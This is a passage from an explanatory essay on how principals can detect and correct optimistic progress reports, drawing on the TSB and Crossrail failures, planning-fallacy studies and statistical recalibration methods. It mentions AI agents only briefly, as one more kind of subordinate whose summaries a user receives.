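# Calibrating progress reports from subordinates whose work the principal cannot see

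## Progress reports and what a principal can learn from them

In a progress report, someone doing a job tells someone who has to act on the information how much is done and how much remains. The recipient often cannot see the work. Ministers do not inspect tunnels and bank directors do not read test logs, so they rely largely on these reports when deciding on budgets, opening dates and cancellations. The people reporting tend to predict completion earlier than it happens. Armies, companies and governments, and lately users of AI systems, face the practical question of how to notice this and correct for it.

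In April 2018 the board of TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, had to decide whether to move the bank onto a new computer system over a single weekend. TSB still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, and had hired SABIS, the IT subsidiary of its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, to build a replacement. TSB had already missed its first date for the move, 5 November 2017. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the bank supervisor's ruling against TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, reports that the second plan, to be "migration ready" by 15 March 2018, also soon fell behind.

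On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca, describing the tests it had finished and saying that, for the few still to run, "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern" about being ready by 19 April. It also passed on assurances from three of its four most critical suppliers. The fourth supplier's assurance arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give Lloyds formal notice. Giving notice meant losing the board's fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system that another firm would have run. On 18 April the directors had a 972-page memo with one paragraph, from Abarca, on SABIS's readiness. The board papers did not include SABIS's letter. The directors went ahead, and once the data had moved they could not in practice reverse the move. The data arrived intact, but branches, telephone banking and online banking all failed to some degree. The disruption affected 1.9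 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve.

TSB's board was the *principal* here, the person or body that receives a report and must make a decision based on it. SABIS was the *subordinate*, the person, military unit, contractor or other party that does or manages the work and reports on it. (Economists say "agent", which is now confusing because it also means a kind of software.) Abarca was between them in the *reporting chain*, the sequence of people a report passes through on its way to the principal.

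SABIS made a *completion claim*, a statement about work already done, when it described tests it had run. It made a *forecast*, a statement about the time left, the cost left or the chance of success, when it wrote that the remaining tests would turn up nothing worrying. The regulator's central complaint was that TSB relied on forecasts where it needed completion claims. Abarca's paragraph, for example, begins with the assertion that SABIS "is prepared" and supports it with SABIS's confirmation that it "will have performed its obligations", so an expectation read like a fact by the time it reached the board. This can happen without anyone lying, and the Prudential Regulation Authority made no finding of dishonesty.

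A claim that work is complete is already true or false when someone makes it, so an inspector could in principle check it immediately, whereas the inspector can only question the grounds for a forecast. But a mistake about how much work is finished also makes any forecast based on it unreliable. Crossrail, the railway under London that became the Elizabeth line, set a new schedule in April 2019 after missing its first. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government's spending, later found that this schedule had been unachievable from the start because the railway was further from complete than either the company building it or its public sponsors understood.

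AI agents are also subordinates in this sense. They are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. A user who leaves an agent working for an hour usually comes back to a summary of what it did, and can ask how long the rest will take or how likely the agent is to succeed.

### When the truth comes out

A principal can check a promised delivery date without an investigation, because by that date the work has either been delivered or it hasn't. According to the National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019), the railway's sponsors decided in 2010 that its central section would open in December 2018, and the company admitted only in August 2018 that it would miss that date. Under the April 2019 schedule, the section was to open between October 2020 and March 2021, 18 to 23 months later. Twenty-seven months after that schedule, the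 section was still shut, and the National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021) gave the expected opening as January to June 2022. A principal can use dates like these to calculate an *overrun ratio*, the time a job took after a report divided by the time the subordinate said was left. Even an opening in January 2022 would have come 33 months after the April 2019 schedule, against a promise of at most 23, a ratio of about 1.4.

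Such evidence can take a very long time to arrive, though. HS2, the high-speed line between London and Birmingham, was due to carry passengers in 2026, and LBC's *HS2 could cost more than £100bn and may not open until 2039* gives the new target as May 2036 to October 2039. *HS2 boss says cost increase is 'terrible news'* (Lancefield and Mansfield, 2026) reports that the project's chief executive, Mark Wild, told members of Parliament he was "very confident" in the new ranges of time and cost. He may well be right, but they will wait about a decade for the opening to show whether he is, and until then they can judge him only on interim milestones and on other projects.

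Many claims that work is complete go unchecked unless someone spends time or money checking them. Slaughter and May, the law firm that TSB commissioned to review its failed move to a new IT system, found that the system had more than 2,000 testing defects when it went live and that the board had heard of about 800, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. If the move had gone smoothly, probably no one would have gone back to count them. TSB's former chief executive, Paul Pester, complained in response to the review that SABIS had tested only one of the two new data centres and that the board had not known. The board disputed parts of the review. TSB (2019) pointed to nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, and to a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, as evidence that had looked good at the time. But it also named inconsistent set-up of the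 two data centres as a key cause of the disruption. Testing both might have exposed the inconsistency, though it would have taken time and money. For an AI agent, the equivalent check is to read the *transcript*, the stored record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. Transcripts are often so long that users skip them.

Some claims are never tested against outcomes. Transport for London's *Transport Secretary ends 'era of neglect' on HS2 with thorough reset* (2026) cites a government assessment that cancelling HS2 could cost as much as completing it. Since the government has chosen to complete it, the real cost of cancelling will stay unknown. Many claims in peacetime armies also go untested. Stockfisch (1976), in *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management*, a study for the RAND Corporation, complained that the Pentagon chose weapons using combat models that nobody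 had validated, fed with data of obscure origin. Analysts in the Second World War had been able to compare their advice with the results of actual operations. Stockfisch thought that field trials could have answered many of the same questions in peacetime, so at least some claims that seem untestable could be tested if someone paid for the trials.

A principal can correct a subordinate's reports through *recalibration*, which uses a rule fitted to past reports and their outcomes to turn a reported figure into a corrected one. Recalibration is impossible without outcomes. If a contractor has sent a hundred estimates and the principal has never learned how long any of the jobs took, the estimates are equally compatible with a contractor who is always right, one who halves the true figure and one who doubles it. The principal doesn't need every outcome, though. Checking twenty completion claims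 picked at random from two hundred gives a usable estimate of how many of the others are false. Checking the twenty that look most suspicious does not, because it will overstate how many of the other 180 are false.

### Bias, calibration and discrimination

Suppose three jobs need 4, 8 and 12 more weeks. Subordinate A reports 2, 4 and 6 weeks, while subordinate B reports 8 weeks for all three.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Average error | Average size of error |
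|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks really needed | 4 | 8 | 12 | | |
| A's report | 2 | 4 | 6 | −4 | 4 |
| A's report plus 4 weeks | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 1.3 |
| A's report doubled | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B's report | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2.7 |

*Bias* is the average amount by which reports miss the truth in one direction. A's bias is four weeks on the early side, and B has none. Bias can come from honest misjudgement or from *shading*, which means reporting better news than one privately believes, and it is calculated the same way in both cases. Reports can also be biased towards bad news. Stockfisch noted that subordinates may hide what they are capable of to get an easier assignment.

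*Calibration* means that each figure a subordinate reports matches what happens on average. B is calibrated because the jobs B estimates at 8 weeks take 8 weeks on average. Similarly, if a calibrated subordinate gives jobs a 70% chance of success, 70% of them succeed. Calibration requires more than an absence of bias. Adding four weeks to each of A's estimates removes the bias, but the job now marked 6 weeks takes 4 and the job marked 10 takes 12. Doubling A's original estimates corrects them because A's error grows in proportion to the length of the job.

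*Discrimination* is how much reports differ between jobs that turn out well and jobs that turn out badly. A's reports have it and B's have none. B reports 8 every time, so any rule the principal applies to B's reports will give the same number every time and cannot separate the short jobs from the long ones. Similarly, if 70% of an organisation's jobs succeed, a subordinate who gives every job a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the principal choose which job to back.

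A principal who scores the two on raw accuracy will prefer B, who misses by an average of 2.7 weeks, compared with 4 for A. With a record of past outcomes, the principal will prefer A instead, because doubling A's estimates makes them exact, while no correction improves B's. Real subordinates' overrun ratios, unlike A's, vary from job to job, and even A's estimates can be corrected by doubling only as long as A keeps reporting in the same way.

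### What a date is for

The value of this information depends on how the principal uses the date. Often the principal needs it to work out how much money to raise. By the end of 2018, Crossrail's funding had risen from £14.8 billion to £17.6 billion, including more than £2 billion in loans, partly because contractors stay on when a railway is late. The forecast cost of the contract for track and tunnel systems rose by £189 million, or 25%, between March and December of that year. Transport for London, which was counting on the fares, had assumed the delays would reduce its revenue by £600 million.

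Dates also determine the order in which work is done. The National Audit Office reports that Crossrail Ltd cut its central programme and risk staff during 2018 because it expected to finish that December, and then struggled to rehire them. Early that year it had also begun alternating train tests with construction. Because the software was late, the tests yielded little and took up time that the builders needed.

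An honest completion date also helps the principal decide whether to stop, and it is most useful while the principal can still cancel or shrink the job. By the spring of 2019 the builders had spent nearly £16 billion, and the auditors judged that there was no going back.

Crossrail Ltd also used dates to push suppliers to go faster, which conflicted with its other uses of them. From 2015 it managed the programme by an aspirational plan designed for this purpose, and presented that plan as the real path to completion. A target can be worth setting even if nobody expects to hit it, but it is useless for deciding when to let the risk staff go.

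Errors in the two directions seldom cost the same. Suppose each week by which the planned date proves too early costs *E* (idle crews, broken promises), and each week by which it proves too late costs *L* (an asset that stands finished and unused). Let *p* be the chance that the job is done by the planned date. Moving that date back by a week saves about *E* if the job is still unfinished, and costs about *L* if it is already done. The move is worth making as long as (1 − *p*) × *E* is greater than *p* × *L*, so the best date is the one at which

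*p* = *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If planning on too early a date is as harmful as planning on too late a date, the principal should choose the date that the job has an even chance of meeting. If too early a date is three times as harmful, the principal should choose one that the job has a 75% chance of meeting. A single estimate from a subordinate, even an unbiased one, is not enough to find that date, because the principal also needs to know how widely outcomes vary around it.

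TSB's choice was different because moving too soon brought one large loss rather than a weekly charge. The failure cost the bank £330 million, according to BBC News, and the fines the Bank of England later announced came to another £48.65 million. Counting only the first figure, a 90% chance of being ready would still have left an expected loss of £33 million. The board could have compared that with the cost of another month or two on the Lloyds system, where TSB's contract allowed it to stay until 2024.

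## Why reports of remaining time lean optimistic

A reported date can be too early because the subordinate underestimates the work or knowingly gives an earlier date than they expect to meet. People in the reporting chain may also leave out problems or shorten the estimate before passing it on. Even when everyone is honest, a principal who chooses the plan with the earliest date will tend to choose one whose date is too early.

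### Sincere misjudgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the *planning fallacy*, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take, even after long experience of similar projects running late. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) traces it to planners usually taking an internal approach, working through the particular job, rather than an external approach, asking how long such jobs normally take.

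The internal approach produces dates that are too early because a plan usually describes what happens if nothing goes wrong. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building that opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Suppose a job has ten independent risks, each with a 5% chance of delaying it. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the job will be delayed about four times in ten, even though each risk looks too small to worry about. Kahneman and Tversky say that planners who add a margin for slippage rarely add enough, because they start from the original figure and stay too close to it.

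Buehler, Griffin and Ross later tested such predictions in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of their honours thesis course, and asked each to predict as accurately as they could when they would hand the thesis in. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date.

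Buehler and colleagues found the same lean in smaller tasks:

| Task | Days forecast | Days taken | Finished by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| School assignments | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Tasks outside school, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School projects, with students thinking aloud as they forecast | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| A one-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

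The averages in the first four rows leave out work that was still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking, so the true gaps were wider.

The students seem to have believed their forecasts. On average they were 74% certain of finishing their school assignments by the date they gave, but they did so only 37% of the time. Still, students who predicted that their thesis would take longer did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual days (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). A principal reading those thesis forecasts would have been wrong about nearly every date but could have ranked the students fairly well by how long they would take. For the school assignments, the correlation was only 0.36.

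When the students thought aloud, 71% of their remarks were about how they would get the work done, 3% were about possible obstacles, and 1% were about problems on earlier projects. They did know about those earlier problems, since students in a classroom survey said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. But they tended to attribute lateness to passing circumstances more when the project was their own than when it was a friend's.

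The students may have finished later than they forecast partly because they put the work off. Those with an outside deadline expected to need 5.9 days, had 12.9 days until the deadline, and took 11.0. Their finishing dates followed the deadlines closely, although their forecasts hardly did. A construction crew working full time on a tunnel has less freedom to delay, so forecasts for large projects may not be off by as much as the students' were.

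### Shading to win approval

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found that the cost estimates used to decide whether to build them were systematically too low. After considering technical, economic, psychological and political explanations, they concluded that error could not account for the pattern and that the best explanation was *strategic misrepresentation*, which they also called lying. On this account, promoters knowingly understate the cost to get their projects built. The study covered costs, but promoters have much the same reason to promise an early opening.

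Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes should fall more evenly on either side of the truth than these errors did. He also argued that honest planners should learn from their mistakes, yet the estimates had not improved over time.

The student experiments weaken both arguments. The students mostly underestimated how long their work would take, although they had little to gain by it, and a history of late projects had not taught them to forecast later dates. Professional planners, however, have records and colleagues to consult, so they ought to learn where students don't. A long run of low estimates from them is therefore more suspicious, but it doesn't show what they believed.

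### Choosing the most promising plan

Overruns can also occur when forecasts are unbiased on average. Suppose five contractors bid for a job that would take any of them 40 weeks. They can't know this, and they honestly estimate 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 weeks, which average to 40. If the principal hires the contractor with the lowest estimate, the job will run ten weeks late.

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) proves a general version of this. Let *Y* be a project's forecast payoff and *X* its actual payoff. If forecasts are unbiased across all proposals, the average of *Y* − *X* is zero. But among approved proposals the average is above zero, because a proposal is more likely to be approved if its payoff has been overestimated by chance. The result holds as long as a better forecast improves a proposal's chances, even if the principal doesn't choose on forecasts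 alone.

The bias grows as the principal becomes more selective. In the example, the principal hired only the lowest bidder, and the overrun was ten weeks. If there had been two such jobs and the principal had hired the two lowest bidders, the average overrun would be 7.5 weeks.

To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau used 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors that averaged zero, and had a simulated planner choose the 100 projects that looked best. With errors of a plausible size, the chosen projects showed large cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. They were still much better than projects picked at random, so the forecasts were still useful.

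Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence of deception by planners, but that overruns alone cannot prove it. Their simulation cannot show how much of the pattern in Flyvbjerg's 258 projects came from selection, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have cost.

Selection also takes effect when a project is approved, which limits what it can explain. Buehler and colleagues followed all the thesis students they surveyed, whatever date each had given, so selection cannot explain why those students finished late. It doesn't easily explain why a new date fails on a job already under way, either. When Crossrail's schedule of April 2019 was set, for example, the sponsors were no longer choosing between rival projects.

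### Silence about bad news

Once work has started, a subordinate can mislead the principal just by leaving something out. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) studied 56 experienced software project managers. The managers biased their reports 60% of the time, according to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article in which Mark Keil and colleagues brought together 14 studies. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. In a hundred reports, more than 40 would therefore make the project look better than it was, and fewer than 20 would make it look worse.

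The motives are mostly ordinary. People want to look competent, and they hope to fix a problem before anyone notices how serious it is. In one of the studies, employees were less likely to report a problem if they were responsible for it or if they thought there was still time to correct it. The second finding is particularly bad for principals because news of a delay then tends to stay hidden in the early months, when they could do the most about it.

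How accurately people report also depends on who receives the report. In 2009 Iacovou, Thompson and Smith published a survey in *MIS Quarterly* that asked 561 project managers how they had reported to the executive in charge of a recent project. According to *MIT Sloan Management Review*, managers biased their reports more when the executive had more power over them, particularly over their careers, and when they trusted the executive less. They reported more truthfully when the executive was candid with them. Other project managers said they would be less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed. One interviewee thought that criticising such a project to an executive vice president would be "career suicide". Another had kept writing reports and escalating problems until the company let them go. A powerful sponsor can therefore bring a project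 money and attention but make its reports less reliable.

A survey of about 250 members of state government project teams suggested that risk takers and people with high career ambitions misreported more than others. So did people in units where self-interest was the norm, compared with units that followed rules or professional codes. Nationality seems to matter too. American professionals responded more strongly than Singaporean ones to promised rewards for accurate reporting.

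Most of this evidence comes from asking people what they had done or what they would do in a hypothetical case. The link between trust and candour could also run in either direction. A manager who distrusts an executive may hide bad news, but hiding bad news may also lead a manager to see the executive as a threat.

Sometimes bad news reaches senior people and they don't act on it. In late March 2013 a consulting firm warned of many of the problems that later affected HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, and some senior White House officials were briefed on its report in April. Some members of Congress said they were still being told in September that the project was on track. The site opened on 1 October and worked so badly in its first weeks that it seemed to endanger the whole health reform. Keil and colleagues found similar cases in companies, including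 three failed Canadian IT projects on which, one employee said, many managers would not accept how serious the problems were. Even auditors told the researchers that executives played down or ignored their warnings. Subordinates who see this happen have less reason to report the next problem.

### What each layer of the reporting chain adds

In a large organisation, the person who knows how the work is going rarely speaks to the person who decides. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) assumed, as Gordon Tullock did, that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. He concluded that they inevitably distort what they pass upward, and that in many common situations the distortions accumulate from one level to the next instead of cancelling out. Officials at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get an overly optimistic picture that also reflects what they already believed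 and wanted.

Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a team leader reports that a job needs 20 more weeks, and four managers in turn each take 10% off before passing the figure on. It becomes 18 weeks, then 16.2, then 14.6, and the principal hears 13.1. Each manager has made a change small enough to defend as confidence in the team, but if the team leader was right, the job will take about one and a half times as long as the principal expects. In general, if the true figure is *T* and each of *n* layers cuts it by a fraction *c*, the principal hears

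*T* × (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

A principal who hears 13 weeks cannot work back to 20 without knowing *c*, and the reported figure depends heavily on it. Cuts of 5% would reduce the same 20 weeks to 16.3, and cuts of 15% would reduce them to 10.4.

The team leader may also be too optimistic, and the errors multiply. The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. A team leader with the same bias would report a 20-week job as about 12 weeks, and after four cuts of 10% the principal would hear about eight weeks.

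Downs offered these ideas as hypotheses and gave no data. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested whether extra layers affect what people send upward. They analysed about 10,000 assessments of proposals for new products and processes at a large consumer goods company, and found cases in which middle managers sent fewer ideas up when the hierarchy above them was steeper. An established economic theory predicts the opposite, because managers can send doubtful ideas up and let their superiors decide if more of those superiors will check them.

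This study examined ideas rather than delays, so it is better evidence that tall hierarchies lose information than that they make it more optimistic. In a laboratory follow-up, people withheld ideas mainly when they felt that their efforts gave them little control over the outcome. Fear of criticism for mistakes seemed to play a minor role, although it is prominent in the research on software projects. Some subordinates may keep quiet about a delay because they think that reporting it would change nothing.

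### Telling error from shading

Suppose a job will take 20 weeks, and the subordinate privately expects it to take 14 but reports 10. The report is 10 weeks short because the subordinate misjudged the job by 6 weeks and shaded the estimate by another 4. When the job ends, the principal learns the total error but can't separate the misjudgement from the shading without some evidence of what the subordinate believed when making the report.

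The most direct way to test whether optimism is meant to impress others is to compare the official forecast with a private one. A contractor's internal schedule or an anonymous poll of the team might serve. A comment on LessWrong's *planning fallacy* page quotes Wikipedia's summary of an experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimistic bias, which would suggest that their usual optimism was meant to impress. Buehler and colleagues looked for the same motive and got a different result. They told some students that the purpose of the study was to compare their forecasts with what happened, which should have made anyone who was trying to impress more careful. Those students' forecasts were just as optimistic as everyone else's. The second-hand summary gives too little detail to settle the disagreement, and the two tests also differ, since a person who expects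 their forecast to be checked still has an audience.

Forecasts by uninvolved observers are less help with this question than they might seem. Buehler and colleagues told 123 other students about the people doing the computer tutorial, including when those people expected to finish, and asked for their own predictions. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, the people doing the work had predicted 5.5, and the true figure was 6.8. The people doing the work had little reason to misstate their forecasts, yet the two predictions differed by three days. So when outsiders expect a later date, a principal has reason to doubt the official one, but not to suspect dishonesty. The outsiders may also be wrong. In this experiment they were too pessimistic, and no more accurate than the people doing the work.

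A principal can also change what depends on the answer, for example by asking for a new estimate once the budget is settled. If the new date is later although the work hasn't changed, the subordinate probably made the first one too early on purpose. If the date stays the same, the subordinate probably believes it. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the planning fallacy often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating, as one would expect of a sincere mistake. But the test isn't conclusive, because they also allowed that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, and a subordinate with a lot at stake in an early date may come to believe in it.

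The cause of the optimism matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. Penalties for missed dates may discourage shading, but they can't do much about errors that forecasters don't know they are making. Getting forecasters to use their own history can help with those errors. In the tutorial experiment, Buehler and colleagues had some students recall how they had done on similar assignments, which barely changed their forecasts. Other students also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. Their forecasts averaged 7.0 days, and so did their actual times. This removed the bias, but individual forecasts still missed by about two days, and were too early as often as too late.

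If people are keeping quiet about delays, penalties are likely to make them more reluctant to speak up. The principal will probably learn more by protecting people who bring bad news and acting on what they say. If intermediaries are shortening the estimate, the principal can ask the team leader directly. If the date is optimistic because of how the winning bid was selected, the bidder doesn't deserve a penalty, and the principal should expect the date to slip and allow for that before signing.

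Correcting estimates with a fixed rule, such as adding half to each one, is also safer when the error is sincere. A subordinate who believes the work will take ten weeks will probably keep saying ten after the principal adopts the rule. One who deliberately understates the time can start saying seven, which brings the corrected figure back to about ten.

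## Correcting a reported date from past records

A principal who has kept a subordinate's old reports and noted when each job actually ended can correct the date in a new report with a few minutes of arithmetic, provided the subordinate still reports in the same way.

### Using the subordinate's own record

Suppose a contractor has finished ten jobs for the same principal. Their overrun ratios (time taken divided by time reported), from lowest to highest, are

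1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.5.

The contractor now reports 8 weeks left. The median ratio is 1.5, so the job has about an even chance of finishing within 8 × 1.5 = 12 weeks. Eight of the ten jobs had a ratio of 1.8 or less, so the job has an 80% chance of finishing within 8 × 1.8 = 14.4 weeks. That later date is the one to plan on if planning too early is four times as harmful as planning too late.

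With only ten past jobs, 14.4 weeks is slightly too early. If the next job resembles the others, its ratio is equally likely to fall into any of the eleven gaps around the ten past ratios, counting the gap below the lowest and the gap above the highest. Eight of those gaps lie below 1.8, so the chance of finishing within 14.4 weeks is 8/11, or 73%. Nine lie below 2.0, which gives 9/11, or 82%, so a principal who needs 80% should allow 16 weeks. The discrepancy shrinks as more past jobs are recorded.

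The median ratio suits a single job. A principal budgeting for a hundred such jobs should use the average ratio, 1.55, because a few long overruns push the total above what the median would predict.

The record must also include jobs that haven't finished. Suppose an eleventh job, reported as having 8 weeks left, is still unfinished 24 weeks later, so its ratio is already at least 3. Adding it leaves the median at 1.5 but moves the 80% date from 14.4 weeks to 16. The reports should also come from a similar stage of each job, since a contractor may be far too optimistic at the start and quite accurate in the last two weeks. You also learn much less about the contractor from fifty weekly reports on one late job than from single reports on fifty jobs.

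The principal can correct percentages in the same way. If a subordinate has called 30 jobs 90% certain and 18 of them succeeded, the principal should read the next "90%" as about 60%.

### When long jobs slip differently from short ones

Multiplying by a single ratio is right only if short and long jobs overrun in the same proportion. A principal with a longer record can check this by fitting a line to the logarithms of the reported and actual times:

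log actual = *a* + *b* log reported + error.

If *b* is 1, jobs of every length typically overrun by the same ratio, and *a* is the logarithm of that ratio. (Subordinate A, whose estimates all needed doubling, has *b* = 1 and *a* = log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms.) Long jobs overrun by a smaller proportion than short ones if *b* is below 1, and by a larger proportion if it is above 1. The three rules below all turn a report of 8 weeks into 12, but give different results for other reports.

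| *b* | *a* | "2 weeks left" becomes | "8 weeks left" becomes | "20 weeks left" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 4.0 | 12 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 3.0 | 12 | 30 |
| 1.2 | −0.01 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |

If *b* is close to zero, the reports barely help predict how long the jobs will take, and the corrected figure is nearly the same whatever the subordinate reports. Random error in the reports also lowers *b*, because a subordinate's longest estimates are long partly by chance, and the jobs' actual durations tend to be less extreme.

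The error term is the variation that remains after the correction, and its spread determines how much margin the principal needs. The logarithms of the ten ratios above average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 80% date for a report of 8 weeks is about 15.1 weeks, close to the 14.4 and 16 found by counting. Ten jobs are too few to estimate *b* with any confidence, particularly if they were all of similar length, so a principal with a record that short is probably better off assuming *b* is 1.

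### Short records

A short record reflects luck as well as the subordinate's habits, and the most extreme records are usually the ones most affected by luck. One of the jobs by the contractor in the example took 2.5 times as long as reported. If the principal had seen only that job, the contractor would have looked terrible, and the correction would have turned 8 weeks into 20.

The remedy is to pull the subordinate's own average towards the average of similar subordinates, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. Working with the logarithms of the ratios, the principal uses

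*w* × own average + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*).

*n* is the number of finished jobs. To get *k*, the principal divides the variance among one subordinate's jobs by the variance between subordinates' long-run averages. If subordinates are much alike but each one's jobs vary a lot, *k* is large and the group average gets most of the weight.

Suppose one contractor's jobs have a standard deviation of 0.28, as above, and the contractors' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.14. Then *k* is (0.28/0.14)², or 4. If the group's typical ratio is 1.5 and a new contractor's is 2.5, the correction changes as the record grows:

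| Finished jobs | Weight on own record | Ratio used | "8 weeks left" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.66 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.94 | 15.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.26 | 18.1 |

The first row applies to a contractor with no record at all, for whom the principal has only other people's jobs to go on.

### Evidence-based scheduling

Joel Spolsky, a co-founder of Fog Creek Software, described a corporate version of this correction in *Evidence Based Scheduling* (2007), on his site Joel on Software. Programmers split their work into tasks of at most 16 hours, estimate each one and keep timesheets. Dividing the estimate by the actual time gives a *velocity*, the inverse of the overrun ratio. A velocity of 0.5 means a task took twice as long as estimated.

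To forecast a finishing date, a computer divides the estimate for each remaining task by a velocity picked at random from that programmer's history, then adds up the results. In one of Spolsky's examples, five tasks estimated at 38 hours in total come to 71.3 hours. The computer repeats this for 100 rounds and converts the totals into calendar dates. If 80 of the 100 dates fall on or before 1 June, the programmer has an 80% chance of finishing by then. For a team, each round uses the latest date among the programmers, because the team isn't done until everyone is.

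Nobody needs to estimate interruptions if the recorded times include them. Spolsky imagines a programmer whose boss sometimes drops in and talks for two hours. If the programmer leaves the clock running, a few tasks estimated at two hours are recorded as taking four, and the resulting velocities of 0.5 appear in the simulations about as often as the interruptions happen.

A programmer whose velocities all lie between 0.5 and 0.7 is too optimistic but gets a narrow range of dates, while velocities from 0.1 to 13 produce a range so wide that any single date means little. Spolsky discards velocities older than about six months because people get better at estimating. He gives new programmers an invented history with a wide range of velocities until they have finished half a dozen tasks. This makes their dates suitably uncertain but ignores what the company knows about similar programmers, which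 shrinkage would use.

Picking a separate velocity for each task also makes the range too narrow if one problem can delay them all. If the contractor's 8-week job is split into eight one-week tasks and each gets its own ratio from the list of ten, high and low ratios partly cancel out, and the 80% date is about 13.4 weeks. That date moves to 14.4 weeks if all eight tasks share one ratio because a bad design or a late supplier affects the whole job.

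The method corrects only the estimates for tasks on the list, so Spolsky recommends adding time for new ideas, integration and testing, and recalculating the finishing date every night. If that date slips by more than a day each day, the team is adding work faster than it is completing it. He also tells managers not to press programmers for shorter estimates, mainly because impossible schedules demoralise people. Such pressure also makes the correction too small, because the lowered estimates no longer resemble the ones used to calculate the old velocities.

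Spolsky wrote that the schedules were extremely reliable as far as Fog Creek could tell, but he gave no error figures, and the company sold the method as part of its FogBugz software. The FogBugz help text, *Evidence-Based Scheduling*, warns users that the first date will probably be much later than they hoped.

### Borrowing the record of other projects

Governments often have to judge a promoter who has never built anything like the proposed project. They can then use a *reference class*, a set of similar finished projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned Kahneman and Tversky's external approach into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster picks a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of its outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution.

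Flyvbjerg illustrates this with a story Kahneman told about a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

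It's only one story, and Kahneman presumably told it because it turned out that way. But the expert knew the history and still forecast 18 to 30 months, like everyone else. He used the history only when someone asked. It also implied a 40% chance of never finishing, which correcting the number of months would not have revealed.

The expert's second answer did not use the team's own estimate. Most official versions of the method keep the estimate and use the reference class only to work out how far off such estimates usually are, just as a principal would use a contractor's overrun ratios. Keeping the estimate makes sense if it helps predict how long the job will take, but if it has almost no predictive value (a *b* near zero), the durations in the reference class are the better guide.

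The corrected figure also allows for problems that nobody has thought of. A list of risks covers only those the planners can name. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, points out that the outcomes of past projects also include the effects of risks their planners missed.

### Official uplifts

An *uplift* is the percentage a planner adds to an estimate to correct it. In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began requiring local authorities to add uplifts when they applied for money for transport projects. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had calculated the uplifts from past cost overruns. A planner would add 15% to the estimate for a motorway to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 32% to have an 80% chance. For a railway the figures were 40% and 57%.

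The consultants Ove Arup soon used these uplifts to review the business case for a second tram line in Edinburgh. According to Flyvbjerg, the promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. With the uplifts, the budget needed was £357 million for an even chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts applied to projects at final approval and the tram line was at an earlier stage.

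Those uplifts covered only cost. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), written for the same department, added uplifts for time. It measures each project's delay between final approval and opening as a percentage of the planned time. The last two columns below apply its results to a project whose promoter expects it to take 60 months.

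| Type of project | Projects | Median delay | Delay that 80% stayed within | Months for an even chance | Months for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
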